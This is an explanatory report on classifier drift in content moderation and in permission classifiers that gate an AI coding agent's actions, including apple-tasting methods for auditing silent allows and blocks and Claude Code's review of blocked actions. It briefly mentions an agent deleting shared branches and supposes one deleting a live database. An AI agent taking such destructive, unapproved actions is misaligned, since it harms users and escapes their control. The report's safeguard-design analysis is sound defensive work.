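YouTube accepted more mistakes where it considered the harm most serious. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

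YouTube made the change deliberately and within months, so it is not evidence of gradual drift. But it left fewer human decisions that could have corrected the classifiers. If YouTube later trained the classifiers on unreviewed removals and treated them all as violations, the classifiers would have learned to repeat their mistakes. The company did not report whether it did this.

### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

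Meta made the opposite choice in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and would require much higher confidence before removing a post. Meta would act on less severe violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that 10–20% of these removals might be mistakes. It then turned off some of its least accurate automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported a reduction of more than 75%.

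These reductions appear to be in the number of mistakes, which can fall because a platform removes less. Meta acted on less content in several policy areas in early 2025. Appeals and restorations also fell, but that could mean either fewer removals or more accurate ones.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta estimates it by having people label samples of removed content, so the figure does not depend on appeals, according to the company's *Precision* (2025). The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

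About 8–9% of removals were therefore still wrong, only slightly below the lower end of the estimate for December 2024. The two estimates may cover different kinds of removal, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

Precision also leaves out harmful posts that stay up. For these, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence changed little in most areas, but violent and graphic content on Facebook became more common:

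| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased further | Changes that Meta made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled samples |
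| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes the increase in the first half of 2025 partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, so reducing false removals probably did increase the amount of harmful content. The later figures are harder to interpret because reviewers had begun to label the samples differently.

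Better classifiers can sometimes reduce one type of error without increasing the other. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that caught violations its other systems had missed. Facebook's overall precision stayed at about 90% over the same period.

### Whether retraining made moderation stricter

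The YouTube and Meta cases show that automated moderation can remove many harmless posts, and that appeals reveal only some of these mistakes. But the cases are weak evidence of conservative drift, because executives deliberately changed the rules and thresholds, and because the posts and the way Meta's reviewers labelled them also changed. A software bug can also look like a stricter policy, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes one that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

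Meta's high error rate in 2024 might have resulted partly from drift. The company says its enforcement systems had become increasingly complex, which would fit the gradual build-up of rules that Blevins predicted for fraud screening. But platforms also add rules in response to new laws, new kinds of abuse and public pressure. Meta has not published a history showing how many wrongful removals came from each cause.

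*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives more direct evidence that retraining can magnify a bias, though not in content moderation. The researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing dataset, using the classifier's predictions to label some of the new images. The classifier was biased towards predicting dogs, and this bias grew more when its predictions supplied a larger share of the new labels. A platform that treated its automatic removals as confirmed violations could have the same problem. Training on human-reviewed posts is different because the labels may be correct even though the posts are unrepresentative.

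No published field study appears to have isolated drift caused by retraining on reviewed posts. A platform could do this by keeping its written rules unchanged and retraining two copies of the same classifier, one on posts that reached reviewers in the usual way and the other on an equal number of randomly chosen posts, also labelled by reviewers. After several rounds of retraining, it could run both copies on the same set of posts and compare how many each would remove and how many of those removals would be wrong.

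## Ways to detect and correct the drift

The most direct way to detect drift in a permission system is to run two versions of the classifier on the same cases, as a platform could do with posts. To correct the drift, the team then needs labels that ordinary use doesn't produce.

### Comparing versions on the same actions

The fixed test set described in the first section should be a random sample of everything the agent proposed, including actions the classifier silently allowed or blocked. The team should keep it out of the training data. Rare, dangerous actions belong in a separate set, because adding extra ones to the random sample would distort the shares measured on it.

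In an invented example, a team replays 400 actions through an old version and a new one:

| Old decision | New: allow | New: ask | New: block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 325 | 13 | 2 | 340 |
| Ask | 8 | 36 | 6 | 50 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 333 | 50 | 17 | 400 |

The new version blocks 17 actions instead of 10, but both versions ask the user about 50 actions, so a team that counted only prompts would miss the change. The new version treats 21 actions more strictly and nine more leniently. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

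To tell drift from a change of mind, the team now needs fresh answers about only the 30 actions whose treatment changed.

A classifier built on a language model may decide the same case differently on two runs, so the team should run the old version twice to see how many decisions change without any update. The sample also becomes less representative as the user's work changes. A team can add a new sample every few months and run both versions on the old and new samples.

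### Why the approval rate can mislead

Many teams probably already record how often users approve prompts, but they cannot use this rate to detect drift. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a month, and the user would refuse 1% of the 800 routine ones, 20% of the 150 doubtful ones and 60% of the 50 risky ones. The system starts by allowing the routine actions and asking about the rest.

| What the system does | Prompts | Approval rate |
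|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 200 | 70% |
| Blocks the risky actions | 150 | 80% |
| Also asks about 200 routine actions | 400 | 84.5% |
| Silently allows the risky actions | 150 | 80% |
| Silently allows the doubtful actions | 50 | 40% |

The approval rate rises to 80% whether the system blocks all the risky actions or allows them all, because in both cases the user stops seeing the prompts they refused most often. Habituation can also raise the rate, even if the rule stays the same.

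### Reviewing silent decisions

The replay shows how the rule changed, but not whether the original rule was right. To find that out, the team can show the user a random sample of silent decisions and ask what they would have preferred. The team should sample blocks and allows separately, because blocks are usually much rarer.

A small random sample of blocked actions can show that a blocking rule is too strict. In the first section, a false block was ten times as bad as an interruption, so the system should block an action only if the user would refuse it at least 90% of the time. If the user would have accepted six of 20 randomly chosen blocked actions, the rule is almost certainly too strict, because six or more acceptances would occur only about 1% of the time at a refusal rate of 90%.

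Silent allows are much harder to check. If the user reviews 300 of them and objects to none, the true rate of unwanted actions could still be as high as 1%. In the same example, the system should allow an action only if the chance of a refusal is below 0.1%, and confirming this would take about 3,000 reviews without an objection. A review of 300 silent allows can therefore catch a serious error but is too small to show that the rule meets the 0.1% limit.

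### Apple tasting

The theory of apple tasting helps a designer decide how often to check silent decisions. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) defines the problem as a variant of the standard model of learning from a stream of cases, and analyses it by counting false acceptances and false rejections separately.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, set out the protocol as a game with many rounds:

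1. The learner sees a case.
2. It predicts 1 or 0.
3. If it predicted 1, it sees the correct label. If it predicted 0, it sees nothing.
4. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, including those the learner never finds out about.

One of their examples is a spam filter. People often don't check the messages it classifies as spam, so the filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers.

In a permission system, tasting corresponds to asking the user. The correct label is 1 if the user would disagree with what the system would do without asking, and 0 if the user would agree. The system can err by asking a needless question, which it detects immediately, or by missing a disagreement, which it doesn't detect. This applies whether the system silently allows actions or silently blocks them.

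### A randomised algorithm, step by step

Raman and colleagues restate a method by Helmbold and colleagues that adapts an ordinary learner to this kind of feedback. Suppose that, if it saw every label, the ordinary learner would miss at most M₋ disagreements and ask at most M₊ needless questions. Over T actions, the adapted system does the following:

1. It gets the ordinary learner's prediction for the next action.
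2. If the learner predicts a disagreement, the system asks the user.
3. If the learner predicts agreement, the system still asks with probability q = √(M₋/T).
4. If it asked, it passes the answer to the learner, which updates its rule. Otherwise the learner stays as it was.

With T = 10,000, M₋ = 4 and M₊ = 10, q is 2%. The system asks at most 200 random questions on average. Each disagreement that the learner fails to predict has a 1 in 50 chance of being found, so the system misses 49 on average before it finds one. After the system finds four, the learner can make no more mistakes of this kind. On average, the system misses at most 196 disagreements and makes at most 406 mistakes of all kinds. Without the random questions, the learner could repeat one undetected mistake thousands of times.

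The formula for q balances the two losses. More random questions mean more interruptions, qT on average, but fewer missed disagreements, at most M₋(1/q − 1). Their sum is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which leads to the published bound of

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

expected mistakes.

The bound weights a needless question and a missed disagreement equally. If a missed disagreement is F times as bad, the same calculation gives q = √(F·M₋/T). With the numbers above and F = 10, the earlier figure for a false block, the system should ask about 6% of the actions it would otherwise block. With F = 1,000, the figure for a false allow, it should ask about 63% of the actions it would otherwise allow. Random questions are therefore a reasonable way to check blocks, but when mistakes are very harmful, the system would have to ask about most actions.

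### How fast mistakes accumulate

Raman and colleagues prove that, for a user who follows a consistent rule, the worst-case number of mistakes stays constant, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on which rules the system has to consider. If the system receives a label after every case, growth in proportion to √T is no longer possible.

The middle possibility arises even for a simple user. Suppose a user objects to only one command out of an unlimited number, and the system has to learn which. If it saw every label, it would find the command after one mistake. If it learns only by asking, its mistakes grow with √T, because it has to keep asking about commands that look harmless. For a user who objects to everything except one command, the system can ask every time and make only one mistake, a needless question about the exception.

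Ignoring constants, √T growth means about 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions and 1,000 in a million, so the share of actions that are mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the system can never completely stop checking.

For the easiest sets of rules, the system needs no randomness. It keeps a list of every rule consistent with the user's answers so far and asks whenever any of them predicts a disagreement. If there are 50 kinds of action and the user always answers the same way about each, the system makes at most 50 mistakes, all of them needless questions.

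In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all the cases in advance and choose their order. Their example is a company that reads job applications and then decides whom to interview, learning from each interview which applications to look for. They proved that this setup adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

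An agent's work determines the order of live prompts, but a permission system could choose the order of its questions about stored actions. Choosing the order doesn't always help. By Devale and colleagues' criterion, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root for the user who objects to only one command.

Real users are not perfectly consistent, so the theory measures regret, the number of mistakes beyond those the best fixed rule would make. Both papers find that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, unless the set of possible rules is too large to learn at all. These are worst-case results, so a system may do much better if its user has simple habits.

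### Apple tasting in a working system

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses apple tasting in a system that learns to label text by imitating an expert. The expert's time is expensive, so the system also uses a cheaper source of labels, such as a dictionary, that is often wrong. When the system's prediction for a word is uncertain, a second classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the cheaper label. The system consults the expert only if this classifier predicts a disagreement.

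If the second classifier wrongly predicts that the expert would agree with the non-expert label, nobody consults the expert and the wrong label enters the training data. A permission system has the same problem when it wrongly predicts that the user would agree with its default decision.

The researchers therefore made the system sometimes consult the expert anyway. The basic probability is

√((m + 1)/t),

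where t is the number of expert answers so far and m is the number of mistakes they have revealed. After 100 answers and three mistakes, the probability is 20%. After 10,000 answers and the same three mistakes, it is 2%. Unlike the earlier method, this one needs no advance estimate of T or M₋, and it checks more often when the checks reveal mistakes. The system counts separately for each cheap label, and it checks more when one label is very common.

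Brantley and colleagues tested the system on three tasks with a simulated expert. Without apple tasting, it learned faster at first but ended with substantially worse results on two of them, finding names in English text and key phrases in scientific papers. On the third, identifying parts of speech in Greek, apple tasting made little difference. Even with apple tasting, the system did slightly worse on names than a version that always consulted the expert when unsure. The researchers think the second classifier became overconfident too quickly.

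### Remedies for a permission system

Random questions are only one way to recover the missing labels. The remedies below differ in which labels they restore and what they demand of the user:

| Remedy | Label it restores | Interruptions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra questions | The user's preference on silent allows and blocks | A fixed share of silent decisions | None from the question, but tired users may answer carelessly |
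| Optimism towards little-tested kinds of action | The user's preference on kinds with few answers | Many at first, then fewer | None if the system asks, but high if it simply allows the action |
| Review after reversible actions | The user's verdict on what the agent did | No pause, but time afterwards | The unwanted action has already happened |
| Expiry of old answers | The user's current preference | Repeated questions about settled matters | Low |
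| Asking instead of silent blocking | The user's preference on distrusted actions | One for each block at first | The user may approve something harmful |
| Rules that the user can inspect and revoke | A correction to a whole rule | None until the user looks | The user may loosen a rule too far |

Optimism means giving an action the benefit of the doubt while there is little evidence about it. For example, an optimistic system would still ask about settings-file edits after one early refusal, because one refusal doesn't rule out a high acceptance rate.

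In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) studied a related method called Thompson sampling. They used logistic regression, as Hedwig does. For each decision, the system draws one set of weights at random from those that fit the evidence so far, giving likelier sets a higher chance, and acts as if they were correct. Weights that rest on few labels vary a lot from draw to draw, so the system often tests unfamiliar cases. As labels accumulate, the draws become more alike and the testing mostly stops.

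For the settings-file edits, a simple version could draw an acceptance rate from the posterior and ask whenever the draw is above 50%. With the uniform prior from the earlier example and no approvals so far, the chance of a question about the next edit is 25% after one refusal, 6% after three and 0.05% after ten. The system therefore soon asks again after a single refusal, which may not be typical of the user, but rarely asks about edits the user has refused ten times.

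Grant and Leslie report that standard optimistic methods can be overly conservative and become competitive only after very many cases. In their simulations, approximate versions of Thompson sampling did better than existing methods. They also prove that Thompson sampling's expected regret grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features. The proof assumes a fixed underlying relationship, so the method would need a way to discard old answers if the user's preferences change.

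Review after the fact suits actions the agent can undo, such as edits to files under version control. At the end of a session, the system could show five randomly chosen changes and ask the user to keep or undo each one. It should record only explicit answers, since silence may mean the user didn't look. Corrections made after the agent acted worked well for the simulated users in the study by Liang and colleagues, but real users will miss some mistakes, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

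An expiry date on a user's answer has an effect only if the system asks the question again. Old answers fade in Ou's gateway, but the fading does not by itself trigger a new question. A simpler design would return each kind of action to the ask band after a fixed period. If a user has settled 60 kinds of action and each answer lasts 13 weeks, they would get up to five repeated questions a week. The designer could reduce that number by letting permission to read files last longer than permission to delete them.

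Asking the user instead of blocking an action is difficult when the user has left the agent to work alone. In that case, the system can block the action immediately and queue the question. The user still provides a label by answering it later.

### Spending a question budget

A user will answer only a limited number of extra questions, so it matters which actions the system asks about. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions a week. The system silently allows 900, asks about 60 and silently blocks 40. The user would accept 24 of the 40 blocked actions and refuse one in 2,000 of the allowed ones. They agree to answer ten extra questions a week, 17% more than the current 60.

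The system could choose the ten at random from all 940 silent decisions, or take five from the allows and five from the blocks. After ten weeks, the results would be:

| | Random from all silent decisions | Five allows and five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about allows | About 96 | 50 |
| Chance of finding an unwanted allow | 5% | 2.5% |
| Answers about blocks | About 4 | 50 |
| Margin of error for the share of acceptable blocks | About 48 percentage points | About 14 percentage points |

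The even split is better because it shows clearly that the system blocks many acceptable actions, though neither choice is likely to find an unwanted allow. To estimate overall error rates, the team can correct for the uneven sampling with Stripe's weighting, counting each answer about an allow 180 times and each answer about a block eight times.

The system can improve further by spreading the five block questions across kinds of action. Suppose it blocks ten kinds, one 22 times a week and the other nine twice a week each. With random selection, each rare kind gets one question every four weeks on average. If the system divides the questions equally among the ten kinds, each gets one every two weeks.

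For a kind the user accepts 80% of the time, the simple rule needs 1.7 answers on average to recover from one early refusal. Equal division would therefore end a mistaken block in just over three weeks instead of nearly seven.

Unwanted allows in this example happen only about once every two weeks, but if each is 100 times as bad as a false block, they do more harm in total than the 24 false blocks a week. Random questions are a poor way to find such rare errors. The team would do better to test the classifier on a separate set of dangerous actions and to review reversible actions after they happen.

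### When trying an action is too dangerous

One objection to exploration is that some actions are too dangerous to try, such as letting an agent delete a live database to find out whether the user would have approved it.

A permission system rarely has to do this, because the user can say whether they want an action before it happens. Asking about an action the system would normally have allowed even reduces risk, since the user can refuse it. Exploration adds risk mainly when the system lets a distrusted action run without asking.

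The system can also ask the user about hypothetical cases. For example, it could show the user a branch deletion that it blocked last week and ask whether they would have wanted it. The agent doesn't take any action, the user can answer when convenient, and the system can choose the cases it would learn the most from. It can also ask about actions that no agent has proposed yet.

People's answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what they approve when they receive a specific request, as in Yan's study. A designer can test for this by asking some users about the same kinds of action in both ways, and should store the two sets of answers separately.

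A more basic limit is that the user's answer doesn't show whether an action is harmful. A user may sincerely approve an upload to an outside service without knowing that the service makes files public. The system would correctly learn that the user accepts such uploads, but not whether they are safe. Asking the user more questions would not help, because the user doesn't have this information.

Labels for harm have to come from sources other than the user's decisions. A team can run an unfamiliar script in a disposable copy of the project to see which files it deletes, study past incidents, or ask a security specialist. None of these methods covers every harm; a disposable copy, for instance, cannot show what an outside company would do with confidential data. A fixed block may be justified for actions such as sending that data out, even if the user would accept them. In that case, the system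 should not treat the user's approval as evidence that the block is wrong.

### When the person's reliability changes

Every remedy that uses questions depends on the quality of the answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies systems that defer to a person whose accuracy changes over time. Drift in the person's accuracy is different from drift in the classifier, but can contribute to it.

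Such changes can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly identified about 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

In the main experiment, published in November 2026, a system classified images or deferred them to a simulated annotator whose accuracy over 50 images followed the record of one of three real people. Standard learning to defer used the same deferral rule throughout. The new method learned how the annotator's accuracy usually changed, and could also use feedback on whether recent answers had been correct. During testing, it got this feedback only for the images it had deferred.

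| Version | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| New method, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| New method, feedback every ten images | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| New method, immediate feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement remained without feedback, because the annotator's accuracy followed the same pattern in testing as in training. Immediate feedback added only 0.36 percentage points for the first annotator and less than 0.1 for the other two.

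The researchers then made the feedback worse in three ways. For the first annotator, the benefit fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when feedback arrived only every ten images, to 0.27 when 30% of the feedback was wrong, and to 0.25 when the system received only a quarter of the outcomes. Delay reduced the benefit most because old feedback no longer reflected the annotator's accuracy.

Feedback was more useful when the annotator departed from their usual pattern. When the first annotator's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 percentage points for five images, feedback added 0.58 points on those images.

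The improvement also held when Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's real answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the gain for the third person was too small to distinguish from chance. The new method beat the standard one in two other tests, on chest X-rays and abusive tweets, again with simulated experts.

A permission system could use the same idea if a user predictably becomes less careful during long sessions. It could save non-urgent questions for the start of the next session, or give late answers less weight. But Mou and colleagues trained their system on examples with known correct answers, which an ordinary deferral log doesn't contain. A team would need some prompts whose right answer it already knew, like the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers.

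Missing labels can affect this method too. If the system classifies a person as unreliable and stops deferring to them, it cannot detect when they become reliable again. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring to them occasionally to check.

### Reviewing blocks and changing rules in Claude Code

Claude Code already lets users make some of these corrections. Its "Recently denied" tab, described in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, lists blocked actions. The user can mark one for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again.

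A retry settles only that action. For a lasting change, the user has to edit the classifier's instructions, which are ordinary sentences. The classifier applies them in a fixed order:

- Hard denials block an action whatever the user says.
- Soft denials block an action unless an exception or the user's clear request applies.
- Allow rules are exceptions to soft denials.
- A user's message overrides the remaining soft denials only if it describes the exact action.

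For example, asking the agent to force-push a branch authorises it to overwrite that branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. This distinction would also have mattered in the incident with the deleted branches.

Users can also write a rule that requires Claude Code to ask before certain actions, such as every push to a shared server. The classifier cannot approve these actions by itself, so the user always sees them, and their answers could show whether the classifier would have judged correctly.

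The user can view, edit and delete their personal rules, and can restore the defaults with one command. With another command, the user can ask a model to point out rules that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to block harmless actions. This review makes it easier to find old rules that no longer serve a purpose, but the user has to start it.

In most sessions, the stated reason for a block is just "Blocked by classifier". The "Recently denied" tab shows the agent's description of a shell command, so the user has to open the conversation to see the command itself. A developer can write a small program, called a hook, that records the exact input of each blocked action. A team could use these records to build a sample of blocks for review.

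The tab lists blocked actions but not silently allowed ones. After several blocks, Claude Code may also offer to draft a list of trusted services for a user who has not written one. Both features help mainly when the classifier is too strict. A user who worries that it is too lenient can add denials or ask rules, but first has to notice what the agent has been doing. They can also make the classifier check every shell command, including those that their narrower allow rules would otherwise let through, but this adds a short wait to each command.
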